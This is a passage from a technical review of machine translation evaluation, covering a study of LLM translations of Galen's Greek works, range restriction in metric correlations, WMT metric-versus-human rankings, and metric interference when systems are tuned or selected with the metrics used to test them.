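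| *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* | 71 quotations, one evaluator | Failure in a well-covered language pair | Cultural content or unfamiliar kind of text |
| Wang and Di | 500 passages, eight systems, 16 raters | Failure on a famous text | Cultural content, old language, or a language pair with few ratings |

The evidence for domain shift is strongest for technical text in common languages, the only setting where researchers kept the raters and systems fixed. For language coverage, the contrast between Esperanto and Fongbe suggests that pretraining in a language matters more than having human ratings in it. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on two small studies that differed in their systems, raters and reference quality.

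Cultural content is the hardest of the three to separate from the others. WMT's raters seldom scored passages that depend on a joke or an allusion, so a metric trained on more ratings of such passages might score them better. But the language-model judges, which were not fine-tuned on WMT ratings, did little better than xCOMET on the novel, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole problem. A narrow range of quality among the translations could also produce low agreement on any of these texts, as it could on the ancient Greek that Zainaldin and colleagues studied.

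## The Galen experiment on translated and untranslated Greek

Comparing how well metrics work on seen and unseen text is hard because the two usually also differ in author, period and language. Zainaldin and colleagues removed some of these differences by using two works by the Greek physician Galen of Pergamum (about 129–216 CE). *On Mixtures* has two published English translations, while *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* (*Drugs*) has no complete one.

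### Design

The researchers took ten passages of about 220 words from each work. *On Mixtures* sets out Galen's theory of the body in continuous argument, while *Drugs* also contains dense recipes. Three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) translated each passage once, which gave 60 translations. The researchers prompted the models to translate as a classical philologist would and to preserve technical terms.

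At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They converted the errors into MQM scores, using weights of 1, 5 and 25. They marked only errors of terminology and content, so clumsy English alone did not affect a translation's score.

The researchers also ran seven metrics, all of which need a reference: BERTScore, the string-based metrics BLEU, chrF++, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and the learned metrics COMET and BLEURT. The references for *On Mixtures* were the published translations by Ian Johnston and by P. N. Singer and Philip van der Eijk. For *Drugs*, Manuela Marai, one of the researchers, wrote a new reference translation and revised it with advice from other specialists.

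### Two disastrous passages

The translations of *On Mixtures* scored 95.2 on average and contained 5 critical errors, while those of *Drugs* scored 79.9 and contained 57. Passages 8 and 10 of *Drugs* account for 43 of the 57. All three models did badly on both, with scores from 0 to 65.8. Without them, the average for *Drugs* rises to 91.4. Leaving out passage 3, which was also difficult, raises it further to 93.1, which is 2.1 points below *On Mixtures*.

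Dropping the worst passages from one text and none from the other is bound to narrow the gap, and the translations of *Drugs* were still less reliable despite the similar averages. Of the 21 translations of the seven remaining *Drugs* passages, 8 had a critical error, compared with 4 of the 30 translations of *On Mixtures*. A reader who wants the general argument could use either set, but one who needs every drug name to be right would have more trouble with *Drugs*.

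The worst translation was GPT-5's version of passage 8. Its 13 critical, 2 major and 15 minor errors add up to 350 penalty points, and the specialists' score was 0.0. COMET gave it 73.3, not far below its average of 80.1 for *On Mixtures*. COMET gave a slightly lower score, 72.9, to Gemini's translation of passage 3, which the specialists scored at 88.3. On average, the human scores for passages 8 and 10 were about 57 points lower than for the rest of *Drugs*, while the COMET scores were 4.8 points lower.

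Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that standard metrics cannot reliably detect such failures, but the BERTScore results in their supplement are more encouraging. All six translations of passages 8 and 10 scored below 89, and the other 54 scored 89 or above. A COMET cutoff of 75 would have caught five of the six, with one false alarm. These cutoffs are easy to find once the scores are known, though, and six translations of two passages amount to little more than two independent cases. Both metrics also relied on an expert's reference translation, which readers of an untranslated work don't normally have.

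### Higher agreement on the untranslated text

The table shows the Pearson correlation between each metric and the specialists' scores, with 30 translations per text.

| Metric | *On Mixtures* | *Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| chrF++ | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BLEURT | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Every metric correlated more strongly with the specialists' judgements on the text without an English translation. Sceptics who expect metrics to be less accurate on unseen text would have predicted the opposite. On the translated text, none of the correlations differed significantly from zero, though with only 30 translations, a weak positive correlation of up to about 0.3 is still possible.

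The metrics probably correlated better with quality on *Drugs* mainly because quality varied far more there, with a standard deviation of 26.2 points against 4.8 for *On Mixtures*. The high correlations depend heavily on the two disastrous passages. Without them, BERTScore's correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.41 and COMET's from 0.62 to about 0.37. Without passage 3 as well, both fall to about 0.14, not much better than on *On Mixtures*.

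The result is also a weak test of the sceptics' view because both texts are unfamiliar to the metrics. COMET learned mostly from modern news, which is very different from Galen's theory of bodily mixtures. The experiment varies whether the translation systems could have seen an English version, whereas Schmidt and colleagues varied whether the text was familiar to the metrics, by comparing news with plant logs.

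The average scores give some support for using metrics to compare whole systems. The specialists ranked Gemini first, Claude second and GPT-5 third on both texts. On *On Mixtures*, where no metric could distinguish good individual translations from slightly worse ones, four of the seven metrics still produced that order. BLEU tied the first two, BERTScore swapped them, and COMET swapped the last two by a tenth of a point. On *Drugs*, five of the seven matched the specialists' order. This is modest evidence, because there were only three systems and the specialists' scores for Gemini and Claude were only 0.9 points apart on *On Mixtures*.

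### Does the BLEU gap show memorisation?

The models may have done better on *On Mixtures* because they remembered the published translations. Zainaldin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the metrics. BLEU was 48.6 percent lower on *Drugs* than on *On Mixtures*, and they report that it was still 47.4 percent lower after they removed the three hard passages, though the scores in their supplement give 44 percent. With those passages removed, the specialists' scores for the two texts were nearly equal. The researchers argue that if the models were translating both texts in the same way, their translations should also have been about equally close to the references. The remaining gap in BLEU suggests that the models were borrowing phrases from the published versions of *On Mixtures*. The researchers regard this as partial support for memorisation and call the evidence inconclusive.

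The argument has a serious weakness, which the researchers list among their limitations. They scored *On Mixtures* against two references and *Drugs* against one. BLEU normally counts a run of words as a match if it occurs in either reference, so a second reference can only add matches. The two published translations differ even in their titles, since Johnston calls the work *On Temperaments* and Singer and van der Eijk call it *Mixtures*. Suppose a system that has memorized no translation writes "a hot and dry mixture", one reference has "a hot and dry temperament", and the other has "a warm and dry mixture". BLEU is 67 against the first reference and 0 against the second, because no run of four words matches the second. Against both together it is 84.

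This effect was large in the published figures. BLEU on *On Mixtures* ranged from 13 to 36 against a single reference and from 24 to 46 against both. On *Drugs*, with one reference, it ranged from 6 to 26. A fair comparison needs the single-reference average for *On Mixtures*, which the study doesn't give. If that average were about 25, the middle of its range, the gap to the seven easier *Drugs* passages would be about 25 percent instead of 44. chrF++ also measures shared wording, but it usually takes the closer of two references instead of pooling them. Over all passages, it was only 11 percent lower on *Drugs*. Percentages on different scales aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large between the metrics fits the idea that pooling caused much of the BLEU gap.

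The remaining gap could still have other causes. Johnston's and Marai's translations differ in style, and a model trained on a lot of academic English may write more like one than the other. On the four string-based metrics, the models' output was closer to Johnston's version in 67 to 73 percent of cases, while COMET scores favoured Marai's in 77 percent. A model that had memorised Johnston's translation would produce the string-based result, but so would one whose usual vocabulary resembled Johnston's.

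The models were clearly not reproducing either translation word for word, because no BLEU score in this experiment was above 46, while Bloomz scored up to 87.6 on the test set it had memorised. They could still have been paraphrasing a memorised translation, which BLEU would only partly detect.

Comparing passages with similar vocabulary is more informative than removing the hardest ones. In three of the *Drugs* passages (1, 4 and 6), 15 to 17 percent of the words are rare, which is within the range for the *On Mixtures* passages (9 to 19 percent) but slightly above their average of 14 percent. The averages below come from the supplement's scores for single translations.

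| | *On Mixtures* (30 translations) | *Drugs*, passages 1, 4 and 6 (9 translations) | *Drugs*, all passages (30 translations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.9 |
| BERTScore | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| COMET | 80.1 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| BLEU | 33.3 | 19.0 | 17.1 |

On these passages, the specialists rated the untranslated text slightly higher than the translated one, although its vocabulary was a little rarer on average. Nine translations are too few to establish that the models did better on the untranslated text, but there is no sign that being able to remember a published translation improved quality. The distribution of errors also suggests that memory is not the whole explanation, because the models should then have done worse throughout *Drugs*. Instead, the worst errors came in the passages full of technical terms, and about 75 percent of the errors in *Drugs* involved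 terminology, compared with 44 percent in *On Mixtures*.

The metrics, by contrast, all scored the nine translations lower than those of *On Mixtures*. COMET's average was 2.8 points lower, although the human average was 1.5 points higher. Someone who had only the COMET scores would conclude that the systems translate worse when there is no English version to memorise. The difference in references could produce this error without any memorisation, because each translation of *On Mixtures* received the higher of two COMET scores.

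A new reference translation of *On Mixtures* would help to distinguish between the explanations. Marai could translate the same ten passages without consulting the published versions, and the researchers could score the models' output against the new translation and each of the two published ones. They would not need to collect new ratings. If the output were much closer to both published versions than to the new one, memorisation would be the likelier explanation. If it were about equally close to all three, the BLEU gap would be weak evidence of memorisation.

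### A Latin translation on the same pages

*Drugs*, which the study describes as untranslated, has no complete translation into a modern language, but it has been translated into Latin. The researchers took the Greek from Karl Gottlob Kühn's edition of Galen's works, *Opera omnia* (1821–1833), which also contains the Latin translation. *Galenus verbatim*, a website with Galen's texts, lists the Latin on pages 362 to 1058 of volume 13, the same pages as the Greek.

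The work has also been translated into Latin, Arabic, Hebrew and Syriac, according to CMG's *Galen Bibliographie*, a list of editions and translations kept at the Berlin academy. The Latin version by Guinterius of Andernach was in print in Lyon by 1552, as *De compositione medicamentorum per genera libri septem*. A shortened English version appeared in 1574. Its translator, Baker, worked from a French abridgement first published in 1545, according to a catalogue record from the Medical Heritage Library.

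Pieces of the work have also appeared in English online. *Poetic Adventures in ChatGPT 3 Translation* (Coughlin, 2023) includes ChatGPT's attempt to translate a poem from *Drugs* about a plaster for snakebites. The poem is in chapter 10 of the fifth book, and the test passages from that book come from chapters 2 and 13, so the post did not include a translation of any test passage.

*Drugs* is about as good a test of whether systems recite English translations as a published ancient text can be, because no model could have memorised the wording of Marai's reference before it existed. It is a weaker test of whether they have to work out the meaning for themselves, because a Latin version that translated the Greek *elelisphakos* as *salvia* would give a model most of what it needs to produce "sage". The experiments with Bloomz showed that contamination can cross languages in other tests, but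 nobody knows whether these three models trained on Kühn's Latin or learned to connect it with the Greek.

If the Latin did help, a work with no translation in any language would be harder still, and the small gap on the easier passages would understate the effect of having no memorized translation. But the Latin did not prevent the models from mistranslating *elelisphakos* and other names with clear English equivalents, as well as some whose meaning scholars dispute. One could look for Latin influence by checking whether the models repeat mistakes made by Kühn's translator.

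### The writer of the references as a rater

Marai wrote the references for *Drugs* and also helped rate the translations. A rater who has already decided what a difficult sentence means may mark other readings as errors. Because the metrics compare the output with that rater's own translation, they would then agree with the ratings for a reason unrelated to quality. The references for *On Mixtures* came from outsiders, so any such effect would raise agreement only on *Drugs*, where agreement was higher.

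This kind of bias is most likely in the names of substances. Of the 57 critical errors in *Drugs*, 20 concerned minerals, and scholars are unsure what some of the Greek names refer to. If the reference translation used one identification and the model's translation used another, both the metric and the rater could penalise a defensible choice.

The bias probably wasn't strong. Marai was not the only rater, no rater knew which model had written each translation, and the raters did not insist on the reference's wording. They scored GPT-5's translation of passage 6 at 95.7, although its BLEU was only 9.1. Passages 8 and 10 also contained many errors that did not depend on one scholar's interpretation. A second team that had not seen the references could quickly rate those two passages, which account for most of the correlation.

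Another drawback of reaching agreement through discussion is that the metrics' correlations can't be compared with a human figure. The specialists agreed on all 60 translations after discussion, but Zainaldin and colleagues don't report how far apart they were beforehand. If two specialists working alone would barely agree on which translations of *On Mixtures* were slightly better, a metric with a correlation near zero might not be much worse than a second specialist.

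### Rare words as a warning sign

The two passages that all three models failed on also have the most unusual vocabulary. The researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked it up in the Diorisis corpus, a 10-million-word collection of mainly literary Greek texts. They counted a word as rare if it occurred there fewer than 50 times. Rare words made up about 40 percent of passage 8 and 43 percent of passage 10, compared with at most 24 percent of any other passage in the set of 20.

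Across the ten *Drugs* passages, this share had a correlation of −0.97 with the average human score. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation was −0.71, just short of significance (p = 0.051). For the ten *On Mixtures* passages, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about −0.12. The measure identified the two very poor translations but was of little use for predicting small differences between ordinary passages.

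Zainaldin and colleagues suggest that words rare in literary Greek are also rare in the models' training data, so the models had little chance to learn them. This is plausible, but the passages also differed in other ways. A model has more chances to make a critical error in a recipe that lists many ingredients, so the score would fall even if the models were no worse at any single word. *Drugs* also lacks a modern critical edition, and copying errors in the Greek may be more common in lists of obscure names. Ten passages are too few to separate these explanations.

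Someone with a large untranslated work may care less about why translations fail than about how easily the failures can be predicted. Counting rare words can identify the pages that need an expert before any system translates them. It requires no reference translation and doesn't rely on a metric that might score a fluent mistranslation at 73. The researchers found that translations were reliable when fewer than about 20 percent of the words were rare and disastrous when more than 30 percent were, but these figures apply to one author, one reference corpus and three models. None of the 20 passages had between 24 and 39 percent rare words, so the study can't show where in that range translations begin to fail.

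## Whether metrics can rank good translations

BERTScore's correlation with the specialists' scores was 0.85 for Galen's *Drugs* but −0.10 for *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. Some of this drop is due to range restriction, meaning that a narrower spread of quality lowers correlation by itself. The drop matters well beyond Galen, because current systems translate much ordinary text well and people often have to choose between two good translations.

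### How much range restriction explains

Suppose that a metric's score rises in a straight line with the human score, with slope b and an error whose standard deviation σₑ is the same everywhere. If the human scores have standard deviation σ, the correlation is r = bσ/√(b²σ² + σₑ²). Now take a second corpus where the standard deviation of the human scores is u times as large. Replacing σ with uσ and eliminating σₑ gives the new correlation:

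r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The human scores had a standard deviation of 26.2 points on *Drugs* and 4.8 on *On Mixtures*, so u = 4.8/26.2 = 0.18. The formula reduces BERTScore's 0.85 to about 0.28 and COMET's 0.62 to about 0.14. For the other five metrics, it predicts values between 0.03 and 0.12, which are too small to distinguish from zero with 30 translations.

BERTScore's observed correlation of −0.10 has a 95 percent interval of about −0.44 to 0.27, so the predicted 0.28 falls just outside it. The prediction is also uncertain, because with only 30 translations the true correlation on *Drugs* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.93, which would give predictions from 0.18 to 0.41. All these intervals are probably too narrow, since the 30 translations come from only ten passages. Range restriction explains much of BERTScore's drop and could explain all of it. COMET's observed −0.07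 is easily compatible with the predicted 0.14.

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear. If a metric's scores changed with severe errors but not with small ones, the slope would be steep among bad translations and flat among good ones, and the formula would overestimate the correlation among the good ones. This may apply to *Drugs*, where two very badly translated passages account for most of the correlation. The formula also assumes that the metric's errors are equally large on both texts, although the texts differ in subject and number of references.

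Noise in the human scores could lower the predicted correlation further. The scores for *On Mixtures* have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If random rating error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the real variation has a standard deviation of only 2.7, because variances add, and the predicted correlation for BERTScore falls from 0.28 to 0.09. The 4 points are only an illustration, because the specialists' agreement before discussion is unknown.

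Range restriction shows that a metric need not have become less accurate, but it doesn't make the metric any more useful for choosing between good translations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 82 percent of pairs, 0.28 to 59 percent and 0.14 to 55 percent.

### The best translations of 2025

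Test sets for modern languages have the same problem. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, a summary of 2025 research by Proietti and colleagues, reports that people almost always rated the top systems' translations at WMT 2024 between 90 and 100. The organisers therefore looked for harder text for 2025. As Kocmi and colleagues describe, they used a model that predicts translation quality from the source alone, and kept the documents with the lowest average predictions. They did this only for news, speech and social media because they didn't have enough text of other kinds.

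Even on this harder test, the best translation of a typical paragraph was close to perfect. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) took the translation with the highest human score for each of 1,409 paragraphs in seven language pairs. These translations averaged 94.2 out of 100 on the ESA scale. The paper then compared three reference-free metrics with the human scores, both on these translations and on all 25,824 rated translations from 37 systems.

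| Metric | Correlation on the best translations | Ranking of systems (Kendall's tau) | Pairs of translations ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| xCOMET | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9% |
| CometKiwi | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6% |

MetricX looks far better than the other metrics in the first column, but this may be largely due to differences between languages. The figure appears to pool all seven language pairs, although Kanojia and colleagues note that ESA scores aren't comparable across pairs. The best Czech–German translations averaged 98.7 from human raters and 3.98 on MetricX, where lower is better, while the best English–Estonian ones averaged 88.9 and 8.26. Across the seven pairs, the correlation between average metric scores and average human scores is about 0.82 for MetricX, with its scale reversed so that higher is better, but −0.35 for CometKiwi and −0.44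 for xCOMET. A metric could therefore do well in the pooled comparison without being able to rank two Estonian translations.

Another result supports this explanation. MetricX's correlation within a language pair averaged about 0.35 across all the rated translations, good and bad. Range restriction should make the correlation on the best translations lower than that, but the pooled correlation for them is higher.

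The first column also compares the best translations of different paragraphs, which nobody has to choose between. The last column is closer to a real choice. It covers weak translations as well as good ones, and the metrics still did only slightly better than chance. This is partly because the ratings are noisy. Two people agreed on only 55 percent of pairs in the German news ratings that Schmidt and colleagues collected.

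Averaging over many passages reduces this noise, but the metrics still ranked systems poorly. MetricX's tau of 0.29 means that it ordered about 64 percent of system pairs as people did, while xCOMET's tau of 0.12 corresponds to 56 percent. Combining all three metrics gave a tau of 0.26, no better than MetricX alone.

The metrics also marked errors in text that people considered nearly flawless. In the best paragraphs, xCOMET marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human rater marked 0.72. In Japanese and Chinese, it marked about 40 errors for every one marked by people, counting only documents in which people had marked at least one. xCOMET's error count correlated only weakly with the human score (−0.14). The human error count correlated more strongly (−0.69), but this comparison favors the human count because the same rater marked the errors and gave the score.

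### Metric rankings against human rankings

The organisers of WMT25 published a metric-based ranking of systems before the human results were ready. For most language pairs, it combined scores from three learned metrics (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) and two language models prompted as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). For each of the five, they subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance from the 25th percentile to the best system, so that a few very poor systems could not distort the scale. They then averaged the five results with equal weights and converted the average to a scale on which 1 is the best system.

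Automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in all but one language pair. When people rated the translations, it did considerably worse than the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues still name Shy-hunyuan-MT the best of the "constrained" systems, which had at most 20 billion parameters and used only public data and models.

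The separate scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* give a reason for caution that can't be seen in the average. The table shows these scores for translation from English into two languages.

| Score | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rank | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
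| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 5.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

All three learned metrics placed Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini in both languages, but both judges scored Gemini higher, in one case by only a tenth of a point. For Bhojpuri, where the organisers didn't trust the learned metrics and used only chrF++, Gemini came first and Shy-hunyuan-MT was 21st of 35.

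The same system finished first in almost every language, which range restriction alone can't explain. When systems are close in quality, a metric's random errors put them in the wrong order, but those errors should favour different systems in different languages. The learned metrics must therefore have shared a bias towards the top-ranked system.

That bias could also have affected which systems people evaluated. The organisers couldn't afford to have people rate every system, so they used the metric ranking to choose about 18 per language pair. For the rest, the metric ranking was the final result. People might therefore never have rated a good system that had low metric scores. WMT reduced this risk in 2026 by having people evaluate nearly all systems.

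There is no official metric ranking for 2026. The closest comparison comes from Kanojia and colleagues, who used the published human ratings. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation written from scratch, they ranked 30 systems by chrF against that translation. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.82, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 91 percent of system pairs. When they used machine-made references for all sixteen language pairs they studied, tau was 0.63 for 38 systems, or agreement on about 81 percent of system pairs.

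These results aren't comparable with the much worse ones for 2025. The 2025 figures are averages of separate rankings for each language pair, and the metrics had no reference translations. The 2026 rankings combine language pairs and include weak systems, which are easy to rank. Raters also saw different passages from different systems, so a system with harder passages may have received low scores from both raters and chrF.

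The human translators' entries are a harder test because they are among the best. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked the WMT26 entries in each language pair with their metric, FACET. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the ranking. Kim and colleagues deferred to the human evaluation on whether that lower rank was right.

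In the ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, the translations from scratch came first. Corrected machine translation came eighth when they averaged over passages and second when they averaged over documents. The two averages differ because each spoken document counts as one passage, while a software document can contain up to 37. These averages cover different passages for different systems, so they can't establish the exact order. FACET's middling rank for the translations from scratch still looks like a serious mistake. Corrected translations keep much of the machine's wording, so FACET may have scored that wording higher than a human translator's.

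### When a metric helps to build the system

Developers may use a metric to choose among candidate translations, to keep only high-scoring training examples, or to reward a model during training for high-scoring output. The system's output then depends on the metric and its mistakes.

Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates is the simplest case. Suppose a system produces 20 translations of a sentence. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 9.3 points here. The expected gain in true quality is only a fraction r² of that, where r is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates:

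r² = 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36

The chosen translation is therefore better by 3.4 points on average, and the other 6 points are the metric's error. Range restriction increases the share that is error. If the candidates are so similar in quality that r is only 0.28, r² is 0.08 and 92 percent of the apparent gain is error. A second metric that has the same errors would also show the false gain.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, define "metric interference", or MINT, as using the same or related metrics both to build and to test a system. They first studied it in the selection of training data. They drew four sets of 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and each of the others contained the examples scored highest by a different reference-free metric. They trained a copy of Gemma, an open language model with 2 billion parameters,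 on each set. The table gives the results for English–Chinese.

| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. All three also scored every model trained on selected data above the one trained on random data, so filtering probably improved the translations. But we can't tell from these scores which filter worked best, because the top-scoring filter depends on the metric used.

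### The effect on related metrics

In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues had Unbabel's translation model, Tower-v2, produce 20 candidates for each passage. They then used Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. In English–Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8, compared with the model's ordinary output. The same happened with language-model judges. In Chinese–English, choosing with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

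A lower chrF score doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. To see what a normal improvement looks like, Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower with a version ten times larger, without using a metric to choose candidates. On more than 70 percent of passages, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the larger model had done better or worse. When the researchers compared COMET-chosen translations with the same model's ordinary output, about a third of passages had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score, many more than in the first comparison. Even where chrF hadn't changed, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average. A 2-point gain would normally mean that people prefer the new system about 95 percent of the time, but that rule assumes nobody used COMET to choose the translations.

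Developers often try to avoid the problem by choosing translations with one metric and testing them with another. Pombal and colleagues found that this isn't enough when the metrics are related. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 on single passages and were trained on similar data. When the researchers chose translations with BLEURT, COMET scores were also higher than the change in chrF would suggest, though by less than when they chose with COMET. Choosing with BLEURT raised the average COMET score in three of the four language directions, all but English–Chinese.

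The distortion also appears when metrics are compared with human ratings from WMT24. A version of Tower that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs in the metric ranking, but not in the human ranking. In English–Chinese, the researchers compared Tower and GPT-4 with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. For the same difference in human scores, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did.

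Kanojia and colleagues' selection of translations shows how much this can lower quality. They collected up to 26 candidates per document from seven models and chose one, mainly by its MetricX score. When people later rated the chosen documents, those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini averaged 79.0 and 80.9, while those from TranslateGemma and HY-MT, two smaller models built for translation, averaged 54.1 and 52.8. Yet across all the candidates for these documents, TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score of the seven models, at 4.63, and HY-MT was close behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

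A 25-point difference is far too large for range restriction to explain. Differences between the documents don't explain it either, since the participating system Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5 on passages where the researchers had kept a candidate from a smaller model and 82.8 on the others. Part of the difference came from speech, where raters judged translations against the video but the metric had only an automatic transcript. Outside speech, translations from smaller models still scored about 13 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Kanojia and colleagues warn that the candidate systems may have been tuned on the same kinds of metric used to choose among them. Google develops both TranslateGemma and MetricX, so a shared bias is plausible but not proven.

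### Correcting a metric that a system has exploited

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which doesn't require human ratings. It uses the fact that interference changes the relationship between metrics:

1. Collect translations from at least one system that didn't use the affected metric, and score them with that metric and several others.
2. Train a model to predict the affected metric's score from the other scores.
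3. Score the suspect system with the other metrics, and use the model's prediction in place of the affected metric's actual score.

If a translation has a COMET score of 90 but its scores on other metrics usually accompany a COMET score of 86, the corrected score is 86. The correction is only partial when the other metrics are inflated too. The researchers expected combining several metrics to dilute the bias of each.

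They tested the method on Tower's WMT24 translations, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on Tower's ordinary output. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of how well a metric ranks systems, averaged over the 11 language pairs and counting only comparisons that involve Tower. The last column compares Tower only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, where available.

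| Metric | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (used to choose the translations) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Every metric was much less accurate when the competing systems were strong. Switching from COMET to another metric would have made the ranking slightly worse, even though Tower had used COMET to choose its translations. The correction was no better than ordinary COMET over all systems and only 0.007 better against the strongest ones. Its effect also varied by language pair. Accuracy against all systems rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for English–Japanese but fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for English–Ukrainian.

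Other versions did better. One, which used only metrics that need a reference and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866 against all systems. But Pombal and colleagues compared many versions on the same test set, so the best result is probably higher than the method would achieve elsewhere. To test the method convincingly, researchers would need to choose the version in advance and apply it to several systems known to have used a metric. Pombal and colleagues point out that little data includes both human ratings and known interference.

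### Why an unseen corpus doesn't help

An unseen corpus prevents a system from reproducing a memorised translation, but it doesn't widen the quality differences between systems or remove a metric's influence on them. A model trained on examples selected with CometKiwi keeps what it learned when it translates a new document. A system that uses a reference-free metric to choose among its candidate translations does so for every text, new texts included. The WMT25 test used recent sources and new reference translations, and the metrics still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in nearly every language pair.

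A new corpus can reduce range restriction if it is also hard to translate, as *Drugs* was. Researchers can deliberately choose hard text, as WMT did in 2025, but the scores then measure performance on difficult passages rather than on the text most users will submit. Hard text also helps only if some systems translate it better than others. If every system fails on the same passages, as all three models did on the two worst passages of *Drugs*, a metric may identify those passages and still be unable to choose the best system.

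Interference is harder for outsiders to discover because, even if a developer discloses that a metric chose the final translations, the training data may contain text that another company filtered with COMET years earlier. Large disagreements between unrelated kinds of metric, like those over Shy-hunyuan-MT, are a reason to suspect interference. Human ratings can then show which metrics were wrong.

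## Judging without a human reference

Researchers who want to test translation systems on a text that nobody has translated have no reference. They can pay a translator to write one, use a metric that needs only the source and the output, build a reference from machine translations, or ask a language model to judge.

### The limits of a single reference

A newly commissioned translation, like the one Marai wrote for Galen's *Drugs*, is a reference that no existing model can have memorised. Researchers can also use it to score any number of systems, whereas they have to collect human ratings again for each one. But it is only one of many correct translations, and a string-based metric gives higher scores to systems whose wording happens to match it.

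Such accidents even out over many passages only if the translator's style is equally close to every system's. Translators tend to follow the structure of the source, which produces a recognisable style called translationese. In *BLEU might be guilty but references are not innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell argued that ordinary references reward this style. According to a summary by Kanojia and colleagues, metrics ranked the systems differently when paraphrased references replaced the standard ones. A system that translates freely and well can therefore lose points on passage after passage, and a larger test set won't correct this.

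Human references also contain errors. In the WMT26 ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, raters marked an average of 0.30 major errors per segment in translations people had written from scratch. Machine translations corrected by people averaged 0.36. Correcting a machine draft usually takes less work than translating from scratch, but the result keeps some of the draft's wording, so a string-based metric may favour the system that produced the draft.

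### Scoring from the source alone

The 2026 results of WMT's metrics contest give a rough idea of how much a reference helps a metric. The table shows a selection, as reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. Each score is an average over eight language pairs. The segment scores are Pairwise Difference Pearson, and the system scores are soft pairwise accuracy.

| Metric or judge | Uses a reference | Segments | Systems |
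|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same ratings and started from the same kind of pretrained model, but only COMET-22 uses a reference. It scored 0.184 higher on segments and 0.138 higher on systems. The two also differ in design, so the reference may not account for the whole gap.

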